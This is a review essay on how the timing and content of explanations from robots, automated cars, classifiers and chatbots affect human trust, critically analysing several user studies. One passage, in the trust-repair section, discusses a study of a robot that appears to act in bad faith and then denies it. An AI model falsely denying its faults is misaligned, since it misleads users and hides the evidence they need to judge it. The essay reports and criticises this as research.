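So people may have cared less about the cause of the error than about whether the robot had noticed it. That would be reasonable, because a robot that places a triangle in the wrong slot and carries on will probably do so again, and its partner has to watch every move. But both messages came with an apology, so the experiment can't show whether noticing, apologising or explaining produced the effect.

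### Explanations against apologies, denials and promises

Tabatabaei and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which don't give a single ranking of ways to repair trust. LeMasurier's team found that specific explanations repaired trust better than general acknowledgements. Kraus's team got better results by adding an apology to the explanation. In an experiment by Karli's team, a promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation of the failure.

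One reason for the disagreement is that "explanation" covers very different messages. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares short and long explanations from a delivery robot. In the short one, the robot admits that it mixed up the room numbers. In the long one, it blames a smudge on its camera, then adds that someone has cleaned the lens and that the mistake won't happen again. The long explanation combines a cause, a repair and a promise, so if it works better, we can't attribute the improvement to stating the cause, just as we couldn't with PLANT's notice.

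The kind of violation also matters. Webb and colleagues cite work by Sebo's team in which an apology helped after a robot had seemed incompetent. The team's *I Don't Believe You* (2019), a study of 82 people, reports in its abstract that participants were more likely to retaliate when the robot seemed to have acted in bad faith and then denied it. Denial is a poor way to build warranted trust, because a false denial hides the evidence people need, and if the agent made no mistake, an explanation would show why. The robot's appearance may also matter, according to the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021), a summary of research that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises.

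Most of these comparisons involve one failure. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared the same four strategies over three failures in *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), and none of them fully restored trust, according to a University of Michigan release. Robert took this as a possible limit to how often trust can recover. Webb and colleagues are less pessimistic, suggesting that the robot kept failing before trust had time to come back. By contrast, PLANT's users had three good days after the bad one.

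Full recovery would also be an odd goal here. A robot that has failed three times is less reliable than people first thought, so trust that returned to its old level would be too high. The finding is therefore only weak evidence against explanations. A good explanation of three failures might leave people trusting the robot less overall but better able to tell which jobs to give it, and a single trustworthiness score can't measure that improvement.

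Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nesset's team in which trust in a robot fell most after its first failure and less after later ones. But if the robot had promised to improve and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had made no response at all. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) warns against overcommitment on the basis of the same work. The warning applies to many explanations too, because telling people that the lens is clean or the software is fixed implies a promise that the failure won't recur. A designer who doesn't know whether the fix will hold would do better to give the cause and tell people what to watch for.

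Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to chatbots built on language models in *Who's Sorry Now*. They showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a research paper or suggested careers based on a gender stereotype. After the user pointed out the problem, participants chose between two apologies at a time. One kind of apology said little more than "I'm sorry", another focused on the harm to the user, and a third gave a cause for the problem. The correction that followed was the same each time.

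Overall, people preferred the apology that gave a cause, and this preference was clear for the booking error. For the stereotype, they preferred the apology that acknowledged harm, and some thought blaming the training data was an excuse. For the invented paper, no preference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The study measured which message people liked, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards, and it didn't vary when the apology came. People can like an explanation that gives them reason to trust the chatbot less. When the chatbot explained why it had invented a paper, it said it had generated text from patterns in its training data without checking it. That gives the user a reason to expect more invented papers and to look up the next reference, including the replacement the chatbot has just supplied.

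## Baggage screening with explanations always, on hard cases or on request

An agent can explain an error promptly only if it knows it has made one. An agent that can't tell could instead explain every output, explain only when asked, or explain only the hard cases, where errors seem most likely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared these three policies in the baggage-screening experiment mentioned earlier. They found no detectable difference in how often people agreed with the AI, but people who had to ask for explanations rated their trust in it higher than people who saw one every time.

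### Thirty-nine bags and three mistakes

Participants searched X-ray images of baggage for prohibited items such as guns, knives and scissors. For each bag, they saw the AI's verdict, said whether they agreed with it and then decided whether to open the bag. Opening it revealed what was inside but delayed the next bag by ten seconds. If they left it closed, they got no feedback.

Participants earned 15 cents for each correct answer on top of a base payment of $8. They had 30 minutes and a countdown clock but didn't know how many bags there were, so any delay might cost them money. For someone who needs 30 seconds per bag and expects to run out of time, a ten-second delay uses a third of the time needed for another bag and so costs about 5 cents. Opening is then worthwhile only if the chance of otherwise getting the bag wrong is more than about one in three.

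The AI was a trained image classifier, but the researchers arranged in advance when it would be right or wrong. It was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Participants who didn't open a bag could check the AI only by eye, so the researchers put the errors on bags that were easy to judge. About half the participants saw three false alarms, in which the AI flagged a harmless object. The others saw three misses, in which it overlooked a prohibited one.

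When the AI flagged something, some participants saw a saliency map, which highlights the part of the image that contributed most to the verdict. Others saw two similar items of the same class from the AI's training images. When the AI flagged nothing, the explanation was only a sentence saying that it had found nothing resembling a prohibited item.

Under the first policy, people got an explanation with every bag. Under the second, they got one only with hard bags, in which items overlapped or lay at awkward angles. Under the third, a chatbot asked before each decision, "Do you want to know why AI made the detection result?", and explained if the person said yes. Combining the three policies with two kinds of explanation and two kinds of error gave 12 groups. Two more groups, one for each kind of error, got no explanations. The analysis covers 280 people, or about 20 per group, after the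 team excluded one person who agreed with all three errors.

The agent made all three of its errors on easy bags, so people under the second policy never saw an explanation of a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a hard-cases policy does cover the agent's errors.

### What people did

The article reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. For example, if people who always saw explanations opened 20% of the bags, their odds of opening a bag would be 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.74 would then mean that the on-request group opened about 30%.

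| Comparison | Behaviour | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 bags against the three errors | Agreed with the AI | 72.7 | 47.6–111.0 |
| Last 24 bags against the three errors | Agreed with the AI | 86.6 | 57.4–130.6 |
| Saliency maps against similar items, during the errors | Agreed with the AI | 0.30 | 0.16–0.56 |
| Always shown against hard bags only, first 12 bags | Opened the bag | 1.41 | 1.01–1.97 |
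| On request against always shown, during the errors | Opened the bag | 1.74 | 1.07–2.83 |
| False alarms against misses, during the errors | Opened the bag | 3.44 | 2.31–5.12 |
| False alarms against misses, during the errors | Asked for an explanation | 30.3 | 11.8–78.0 |
| Last 24 bags against first 12 | Asked for an explanation | 0.43 | 0.35–0.53 |

The first two rows come from the 121 people who saw explanations with every bag or not at all. They mostly show that people noticed the errors. If people agreed with 95% of the correct verdicts, an odds ratio of 72.7 means they agreed with about 21% of the wrong ones. Rejecting an obviously wrong verdict is part of warranted trust and doesn't require losing faith in the AI. A better sign of lost trust would be a reluctance to accept correct verdicts afterwards. Agreement over the last 24 bags was about as high as before the errors, although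 the average could hide some hesitation over the first few.

Delivery policy had no significant effect on agreement (p = 0.928) or on the accuracy of people's final decisions (p = 0.306). This is weak evidence that timing doesn't affect reliance, because the task made an effect hard to detect. The AI was right about 36 bags and obviously wrong about three. In a pilot study, people without any AI got 91.3% of the bags right, so participants could do well while ignoring both the AI and its explanations.

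The content of the explanation made more difference. During the errors, people with saliency maps agreed with the AI less than people who saw similar items, and more of their final decisions were correct. On a false alarm, a saliency map highlights the harmless object that the AI has mistaken for a knife. The similar items are two pictures of real knives, which only show what knives look like and may make the mistake seem more plausible. However, only about 80 of the 232 people in this analysis could have seen either kind of explanation during the errors, because the others saw misses instead of false alarms or were under the hard-bags policy. Either the effect must have been large among those 80, or the two groups must have formed different habits over the first 12 bags.

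People who had to ask for explanations opened more bags during the errors than people who always saw them (p = 0.027). This probably wasn't because some of them were deciding without an explanation, since people under the hard-bags policy had no explanation at that point either and opened about as many bags as those who always saw one. Perhaps the chatbot raised slight doubt about its verdict by asking people whether they wanted to know the reason for it. Checking more while the AI is failing is a good response. It didn't measurably improve accuracy here, presumably because people could already see that the AI was wrong, but it might where errors are harder to spot.

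### Why asking went with higher trust

Participants rated 12 statements about the AI on a seven-point scale before the first bag and after the last. The on-request group had higher odds than the always-shown group of giving a more favourable rating for trust in the AI (odds ratio 3.04, interval 1.25–7.41), confidence in it (2.87, 1.12–7.36) and its dependability (3.79, 1.61–8.95). People who saw explanations only for hard bags also rated the AI as more dependable than people who always saw them (2.70, 1.19–6.13).

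Wang and colleagues suggest that constant explanations tired people or drew attention to the AI's flaws. Either effect should have left the group that always saw explanations with less trust than the groups that got none, but those groups didn't differ significantly on any of the 12 statements. *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, also provides some evidence against fatigue. When explanations were always on, people took longer to choose but were more satisfied with the recommendations than people who got no explanation.

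So asking may have raised trust, rather than constant explanation lowering it. People who can request an explanation have some control over the exchange, and they may see the offer itself as a sign of openness, as users possibly did with the button in PLANT. Testing this would require comparing the on-request group with people who got no explanations, but the article reports that comparison only for the always-shown group. The comparison would also mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of being asked, because the groups without explanations never saw the chatbot's question.

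The trust results are also less certain than the individual odds ratios suggest. Comparing three policies in pairs on 12 statements gives 36 comparisons, and about two would reach significance by chance. The article mentions no correction for this, and none of the differences between policies would remain significant after a strict one. The significant results are mostly in the same direction, but chance results would tend to be too, because the statements measure much the same thing. The article also does not establish whether the difference in trust developed during the task or already existed at the first questionnaire.

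The analysis also left out eight of the 79 people in the on-request group because they hadn't viewed explanations both before and after the errors. Everyone in the other two groups saw explanations automatically, so the team had nobody to remove from those groups for this reason. Leaving the eight out made explaining on request look better than it was if they trusted the AI too little to bother asking, and worse if they trusted it so much that they saw no need to ask.

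Even if the difference is real, it isn't a gain in warranted trust, because the AI had the same record under every policy. Most ratings became more favourable between the first questionnaire and the last, despite the AI's errors. Some general increase made sense, because the tutorial had told participants that the AI was 84.7% accurate and it was correct on 92% of the bags they saw.

The dependability rating under the hard-bags policy is a little worrying for the same reason, since those participants never saw the AI explain a mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend that a system identify difficult cases from signs such as its own low confidence, explain those unprompted and explain the rest only on request. That would save users' time, but they would get no unprompted explanation when the system is confident and wrong.

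### What made screeners ask

The 71 people left in the on-request group asked for explanations more often during false alarms than before them, and less often during misses. Surprise alone doesn't seem to explain this difference, because someone who can see a knife in the image also has reason to wonder why the AI cleared the bag, and a missed knife is a more serious mistake than an unnecessary search. But by the 13th bag, participants had probably learned that the explanation for a clear bag was one sentence with almost no information. Wang and colleagues think that people stopped asking for this reason, and that an alarm also prompts people to investigate more than a clear result does.

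The same pattern could have appeared even if participants did not react to the errors. Two thirds of the bags on which the AI was right contained a prohibited item, so the usual request rate mixes alarms with "clear" verdicts. During the errors, each participant saw only one or the other. Suppose people always ask about 70% of alarms and 7% of "clear" verdicts. Their overall rate on bags the AI gets right is 49%. It rises to 70% for people who get three false alarms and falls to 7% for people who get three misses, which gives an odds ratio of 31, close to the one in the table. A fairer test would compare false alarms with correct alarms on equally easy bags, and misses with correct "clear" verdicts.

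In the pilot study, people asked for explanations more often when bags were difficult, which fits the idea that they ask when they can't judge a bag themselves. It also means that they would make some requests even if the AI never did anything unexpected.

Participants requested explanations less often after the errors (odds ratio 0.43). At that ratio, someone who requested explanations for 60% of the first 12 bags would request them for about 39% of the last 24. The true decline may have been steeper, because the analysis excluded anyone who requested explanations before the errors but never afterward.

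Wang and colleagues interpret the decline in requests as a possible loss of trust, with people no longer caring why the AI reached its verdicts. This seems inconsistent with the trust ratings, which had risen by the end. It also conflicts with their suggestion elsewhere in the article that a request made while trust is high may be a sign that trust is slipping. If so, fewer requests after the errors would be a sign that trust was holding.

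The result could have simpler causes. By the last 24 bags, participants had seen the errors, but they had also learned what the explanations looked like and had less time left. Since every participant saw the errors at the same point, the experiment can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of practice. A comparison group whose AI never failed would have helped to separate them.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) shows how practice alone might produce such a decline. Participants could change the features that a model had detected in an image and see how its prediction responded. They mostly did this less over time, apparently because they had learned how the model behaved. But lay participants kept correcting features the model had got wrong, at a steady rate of about two per image. If the screeners did something similar,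 the fall in their requests would reflect learning, much as Papagni and colleagues expect once an agent is familiar.

People who ask an AI for its reasons may also trust it more than people who check the facts themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who trusted the AI more made slightly more use of its explanations. By analogy, a screener who has lost trust in the AI would open the bag, while one who asks for an explanation still thinks the AI's reasons are worth hearing. An agent that treated every request for an explanation as a sign of distrust would often be wrong.

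### A dating site with too few or too many matches

The baggage experiment can't separate surprise from error, because the AI surprised people only by being wrong. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a fictitious dating site. The 227 participants, all single, answered questions about themselves and what they wanted in a partner. The site told them it normally generates five "Top Picks" for each user. It then gave them five, or said that this time it had found two or ten.

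The researchers gave each participant one of these three outcomes and one of three levels of explanation of the matching algorithm (detailed, concise or none), which made nine groups of about 25 people. Participants could ask for more information about their results before they rated their trust in the system, according to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's release about the study.

Detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site gave people more or fewer picks than the five it had promised. Concise explanations worked better when it gave them exactly five. According to the release, a simple explanation was instead enough for people who got ten picks, and people who got five trusted the site without needing any explanation. The article's abstract is the better guide to the results. In both accounts, people who got too few picks needed the most detail.

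The ten-pick result is the most interesting for Papagni and colleagues' proposal that even a good surprise could unsettle people if nobody explained it. Yuan Sun, the lead author, had expected people to take a good result at face value, but "they were curious." Her co-author Shyam Sundar suggests that people with unexpectedly many matches may worry that their criteria are too broad. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports that people also wanted reasons when a robot behaved unexpectedly without failing. In those cases they wanted to understand how the robot thinks, whereas after a failure they wanted to fix it.

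An earlier experiment by Springer and Whittaker suggests why a long explanation can do harm when nothing surprising has happened. They studied a system that estimates from a piece of writing whether its author feels positive or negative. Showing users how the system worked limited the damage when its estimate violated their expectations. When the estimate matched their expectations, the same information could make the system seem less accurate. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), they attribute this to the details disrupting users' existing theory of how the system works.

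Whether that is a harm depends on whether the user's theory is right. If it is wrong, upsetting it may be the first step towards warranted trust, and the same paper concedes that designers need to expose and correct false assumptions. The dating experiment can't settle this because there were no real dates, so nobody could find out whether the picks were good. The higher trust shows only that the explanations were persuasive or reassuring.

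The two experiments also differ in whether the agent could detect that it had surprised someone. The dating site promised five picks, so it could tell when it had broken that promise, but the baggage AI had no such signal. Designers can use the dating site's approach wherever an agent states in advance what it will deliver, such as a number of results or an arrival time. The navigation app could explain whenever its estimate turns out to be 20 minutes off.

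More importantly for repeated use, the dating site's users encountered it only once, so they had no chance to learn whether the explanation was worth reading. The screeners had 12 bags to learn from, and if Wang and colleagues are right about the misses, the screeners gave up on the uninformative explanation. If a dating site returned two picks every week with the same paragraph about its algorithm, requests for the explanation might well fall in the same way, however disappointed its users were.

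### Wanting an explanation and asking for one

When asked, people say they want explanations in many situations. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos covering seven types of situation, including successes, errors and tasks the robot could not do. Participants rated several possible robot responses, such as apologies and requests for help. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot worked as normal.

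In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. In all six versions, people thought the robot should explain. So a robot may still need to explain a failure even when it gives its user a visible clue to the cause.

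Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people about a robot that helps clean a kitchen. The participants wanted explanations in surprising situations and preferred short ones that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances behind it. The researchers used these findings to develop one algorithm that identifies surprising actions and another that composes the explanation, so the robot can explain its actions without being asked.

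These studies support the claim that surprise makes people want an explanation, but they probably overstate how often people would ask for one. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that people tend to accept an explanation when a researcher offers one, because accepting seems to have no downside. Open questions avoid this problem but require people to imagine what they might have wanted. The baggage experiment had a milder form of the first problem, since its chatbot offered an explanation before every decision, but accepting took a few seconds. Without such an offer, our commuter would have to think of asking, find the right button and read the answer while driving or before setting off, so a real app would probably get far fewer requests than the experiment recorded.

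*Identifying Explanation Needs* proposes that systems instead watch for indirect signs, such as a user repeatedly switching between screens or looking puzzled. Such signs are ambiguous too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) recorded how often people clicked or hovered over explanations in a tool for assessing the fairness of algorithms. The counts were unrelated to how well people understood the tool, because curious and confused users both clicked and hovered.

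Some participants hurried through the tutorial without opening the details, and several of them turned out to be overconfident, so people who skip explanations don't necessarily understand. Explaining only on request would give these people the fewest explanations. Users of the fairness tool wanted the explanations to stay available after the tutorial, and one had been confused about a comparison until they hovered over it. Keeping explanations available helps people who realise they are confused, but overconfident users have no reason to look at them.

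## Before or after each action: automated vehicles and a biased classifier

An agent can explain an action before or after taking it. Automated cars are useful for studying the difference, because a passenger who doesn't know why the car is braking may be alarmed at once. In a driving simulator at the University of Michigan, people trusted the car more when it explained an unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds in advance than when it explained straight afterwards. But the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the early and late explanations accompanied different manoeuvres.

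### Seven seconds before or one second after

In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues put 32 people in a stationary Nissan surrounded by screens. Each person took four fully automated drives of six to eight minutes. Every drive included three unexpected events: one involving another driver, one involving a police vehicle and one change of route. The car always responded sensibly.

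On one drive the car gave no explanation. On the others it explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, within a second afterwards, or in advance with a request for permission. The team had already published preliminary results from eight people under the same four conditions in *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018). The table gives the averages for those eight people, with examples of the spoken messages from the full study.

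| Explanation | Example | Trust (1–7) | Trust rank (1 = most) | Anxiety (1–7) | Preference (1–7) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| 7 seconds before | "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| Within 1 second after | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| Before, with permission | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" | 5.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |

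None of these differences was significant, and Haspiel and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from them. The eight people were probably an early part of the 32, so the two papers don't count as independent evidence.

In the full study, trust ratings were significantly higher with the advance explanation than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a later explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). Explaining made no clear difference when timing was ignored, as the average rating for the early and late explanations did not differ significantly from the rating for no explanation (p = 0.48). Du and colleagues think timing could account for a conflict in earlier research, since three studies in which explanations improved attitudes to a car gave them in advance, while one that found no significant gain in trust gave them afterwards.

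People also liked the car more when it explained in advance than when it gave no explanation or asked for permission. Du and colleagues say their results also support their hypothesis that people would prefer early explanations to late ones, but they don't list that comparison among the significant ones for preference.

Anxiety (p = 0.67) and mental workload (p = 0.09) did not differ significantly. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, called the anxiety result surprising in a University of Michigan release, because trust usually brings calm. But participants sat in a parked Nissan, where they were in no danger, and had little anxiety to relieve. Anxiety averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and workload averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20.

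People rated the car as less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it explained and went ahead. Yet when they ranked the four methods by trust at the end, they placed permission about level with the advance explanation, and both well above the other two. The ranking form used descriptions such as "Information provided before events", so people may have ranked the policy that sounded best rather than the drive on which they had trusted the car most.

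### Why a warning might prevent a surprise

Du and colleagues argue that an advance explanation deals with a passenger's concerns before they arise and gives her time to prepare. Suppose the car announces that an oversized vehicle is blocking the road and that it will slow down. When it brakes seven seconds later, she expects it. If it brakes first, she has to wonder whether something is wrong, and the explanation has to change a judgement she has already begun to form. In Papagni and colleagues' terms, the warning prevents the surprise from reopening the question of trust, while a later explanation can only help to settle it.

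An advance explanation is also easier to check. The passenger can look up, see the oversized vehicle and notice whether the car slows down. She may not be able to check a later explanation, because the obstacle is already behind her. If the car names an obstacle before she has seen it, she also gets some evidence that its sensors work. This could make her trust better warranted, but the experiment didn't test that, because the car drove equally well in all four conditions.

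Little research supports the choice of seven seconds. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues found that 17 people playing a game needed an average of 2.58 seconds to act on a brief cue, close to the three seconds their model of attention had predicted. A spoken sentence about traffic takes longer to hear and understand than a cue that names a colour, so seven seconds seems reasonable for a car, but five or ten might work as well.

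The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because each condition in the Michigan experiment used a different set of three events. The advance explanations accompanied an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and an approaching police car, while the later ones accompanied a police car on the shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. Swerving round a stopped truck may be more unsettling than slowing down behind a large vehicle, regardless of the explanation. The team could have ruled this out by rotating the events among the conditions.

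The other is the trust questionnaire, which included a question about how well people could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment. A car that announces its next move is more predictable by definition. If the announcements raised that answer by two points and left the other six unchanged, the average would rise by 0.29, about as much as the difference among the first eight people.

A car also can't always explain its actions in advance. At 100 km/h, it travels about 190 metres in seven seconds, and its systems often can't predict that far ahead that it will have to brake. Robert says that advance explanations will depend on cars having better information about road and traffic conditions. Until they do, cars will often be able to explain the most alarming manoeuvres only afterwards.

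### A misreported result

Some later papers overstate these findings. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, cite Haspiel and colleagues for an experiment with explanations seven seconds before an action, one second before it and seven seconds after it, and say that earlier explanations led to higher understanding. But Haspiel's team gave no explanations one second before or seven seconds after an action. They also reported trust, anxiety, preference and workload rather than understanding, and found nothing significant.

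The version with three time points would be valuable if it existed, because it would show whether a one-second warning is enough. The Michigan experiments can't show that, since their only advance explanations came seven seconds before the action.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) also cites the eight-person paper as concluding that drivers favour explanations just before an action. The full study is a better source for that claim.

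### When the AI is biased

The simulated car always drove well, but in *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) varied the quality of the agent as well as the timing of its explanations. Their 303 participants used an AI whose performance was either biased or unbiased, and saw explanations before its output, after it or both. The researchers measured how well participants thought they understood the AI, how satisfied they were with the interface, and whether they felt they trusted the AI to the right degree (perceived trust calibration).

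Explanations given beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while those given afterward seemed better when it was not. People who saw both tended to report better calibration whether or not the AI was biased, although there were concerns that the two explanations repeated each other.

The first result may arise because an advance explanation tells people what to watch for before they see a biased output. If there is no bias, the same explanation may only raise doubts, as in Springer and Whittaker's experiment. A designer can't easily act on this result, because she would need to know whether her AI is biased to choose the timing, and if she knew it was, she should correct the bias or at least tell people about it. Explaining both before and after avoids the choice, but people who saw both explanations received more explanation overall, so their higher ratings may have little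 to do with timing.

More importantly, perceived calibration is a self-report. People can't judge whether they trust an AI to the right degree without knowing how good it is, which is what they are trying to find out. A user who accepts every output of a biased AI may feel sure that she is judging it well, while another who rejects most of the biased outputs may worry that she is being unfair. The first would report better calibration even though the second's trust would be more warranted. Two explanations might help people detect bias or only make them feel well informed. To find out which, researchers would need to count how many biased and unbiased outputs people accepted.

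### Before or after the person decides

When an agent advises rather than acts, an explanation can also come before or after the person has made a decision. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants had to predict which of 15 students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and others had to make a first decision before seeing it. Half of each group also saw which three facts about the student best supported the suggestion. Nobody learned whether a decision had been correct until the end. The analysis covers 298 people.

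| Trust (1–5) | Suggestion shown at once | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with slightly higher trust when people had decided first and slightly lower trust when they hadn't. The two effects differed by 0.30 points, a significant interaction (p < 0.01). Someone who has already studied a student's grades can compare the explanation with her own reasons. Spillner and colleagues suggest a similar reason why participants who felt they knew the subject also reported more trust when they decided first.

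The AI was equally accurate in every group, so higher trust was not better warranted. Deciding first increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 1.6. For example, if people who saw the suggestion at once accepted 40% of the wrong ones, people who decided first would accept about 51%. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either workflow.

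This was unexpected, because designers often recommend having people decide first so that they think for themselves. An earlier experiment by Buçinca's team found that deciding first reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did, and veterinary radiologists in another study agreed with an AI less often when they decided first. The new result rests on only four wrong suggestions, so it may partly reflect those four students. It is still a reason not to assume that deciding first will protect people from bad advice.

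People who decided first often paid little attention to the explanation that followed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), the same team analysed 283 people who had worked this way, including groups that received the explanation as text or a bar chart. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

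In that case, however, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across all cases, they spent about 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. This fits Papagni and colleagues' claim about surprise, but if a person and the AI make the same mistake, nothing prompts the person to read the explanation that might have revealed it.

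Smaller changes in timing may matter less. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Depending on the group, the model's written reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or when the person clicked a button. Trust in the information averaged 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 out of 5, and neither trust nor the share of answers people accepted differed significantly between groups. With about 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. People did trust the information more when the reasoning was correct (4.09) than when it contained an error (3.81). Each person saw both kinds of reasoning over six questions.

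### From one ride to many

The Michigan participants experienced each policy for three events before moving on to the next. This probably made the differences between policies more noticeable, because a late explanation may seem worse to someone who has just had an early one than to someone whose car always explains afterwards.

The difference between explaining before and after an action may also shrink with use, because an explanation given after one action also precedes the next action of the same kind. A passenger who learns that the car changed lanes because of a police vehicle on the shoulder can expect the same manoeuvre the next time the car passes one. Explaining beforehand should therefore help most with actions that are rare or new to the passenger.

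The interruptions, by contrast, continue. Two rides a day with three events each would mean 30 announcements in a working week. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) compared two announcement policies with 41 passengers in a virtual-reality car. Under the first, the car spoke at the start of every event. Under the second, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the second policy more appropriate and much less disruptive, and their trust did not differ between the two.

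That suggests a car can leave some events unexplained, or explain them late, without a large loss of trust. But it doesn't prove that trust was equal, and the selective policy mixed delay with silence, so we can't tell what effect either had alone. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) criticizes the earlier research for comparing explanations before and after an action while ignoring how much the need for an explanation varies with the driving situation. In an on-road study by Kim's team, passengers preferred explanations in risky traffic to a continuous commentary.

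None of this shows how advance explanations affect trust once the agent starts making mistakes. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) comes closer, because it measured trust repeatedly during automated drives that included malfunctions. Trust fell after a malfunction and then recovered, but it did not fall in a group that received more information about the system. PLANT's opening description did not prevent such a drop. Steady trust after a malfunction is desirable only if the information gave people good reason to expect that the car would otherwise drive well.

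## Explaining at intervals or when trust is low

An agent can explain on a schedule or when a person's trust seems too low, instead of always, on request or after errors. Researchers have so far found little difference between continuous and occasional explanations. Explaining when trust is low looks more promising. In one set of experiments, it increased people's acceptance of good advice more than their acceptance of bad advice. But those people reported their trust after every decision, and attempts to infer trust from behaviour have mostly worked poorly.

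### A robot that reports how far it trusts its partner

Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared continuous and occasional explanations of a robot's trust in its human partner in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (2025). They had 120 people each play a ten-minute search-and-rescue game with the robot. It tracked its trust by separately estimating whether the person was able and willing to search rooms, clear obstacles and rescue victims. Each event changed an estimate by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. For example, sending the robot to a critically injured victim who wasn't there lowered an estimate by 0.4.

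One group heard nothing about the tally, and the other five learned about it in different ways. The article gives averages only where a group differed significantly from the first, so a dash in the table means there was no significant difference.

| What the robot showed | When | Trust in the robot (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Robot's estimate of the person's competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its trust | Never | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
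| Bar chart without reasons | Continuously | – | – | 0.80 |
| Short messages with reasons | At each change | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Charts with reasons | Continuously | 4.24 | 4.31 | – |
| Text summary with reasons | Twice in the game and at the end | 4.09 | 4.51 | – |
| Chart summary with reasons | Occasionally | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four versions with reasons raised trust and satisfaction, but the bare chart did not. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that showing the tally helps only when it is explained. But the bare chart didn't differ significantly from the other four versions, which makes their conclusion less certain.

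Timing seems to have mattered little. Trust averaged 4.18 in the two real-time versions with reasons and 4.10 in the two versions that gave explanations occasionally. If each group had 20 people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +0.3, so a large advantage either way is unlikely. But a different student designed each of the five versions, and they differed in more than timing. The text summaries paused the game, and the last one came just before the questionnaire, when it could most easily affect the answers.

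The robot raised its competence estimates when people announced where they would search or agreed to help with an obstacle, so the higher estimates don't show that people rescued victims faster. Someone who can see which actions raise the robot's trust can do them more often. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they communicated, worked together or followed the robot's suggestions.

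The robot's trust was high in every group, so most of its messages were favourable. People may have trusted the robot more simply because it thanked them and told them they were doing well. The messages also contained little about how well the robot itself worked, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted.

### Progress updates from an assistant at work

Assistants built on language models may take several steps to answer a request, so the question of how often to explain arises even within a single request. Commercial products differ widely. Cursor, a programming tool, reports almost nothing until it has finished, while Manus, a general-purpose agent, describes each step.

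Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, compared the two approaches with 45 employees of a car company. Participants sat in a mock-up of a car and asked a voice assistant for things such as directions to a contact who had emailed his address, with a charging stop if the battery ran low. One version displayed "I am planning" and then stayed silent until it gave its full answer. The other gave an update every five seconds, for instance that it had found the contact or was checking the battery, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions took 26 seconds for a simple request and 45 seconds for a complex one.

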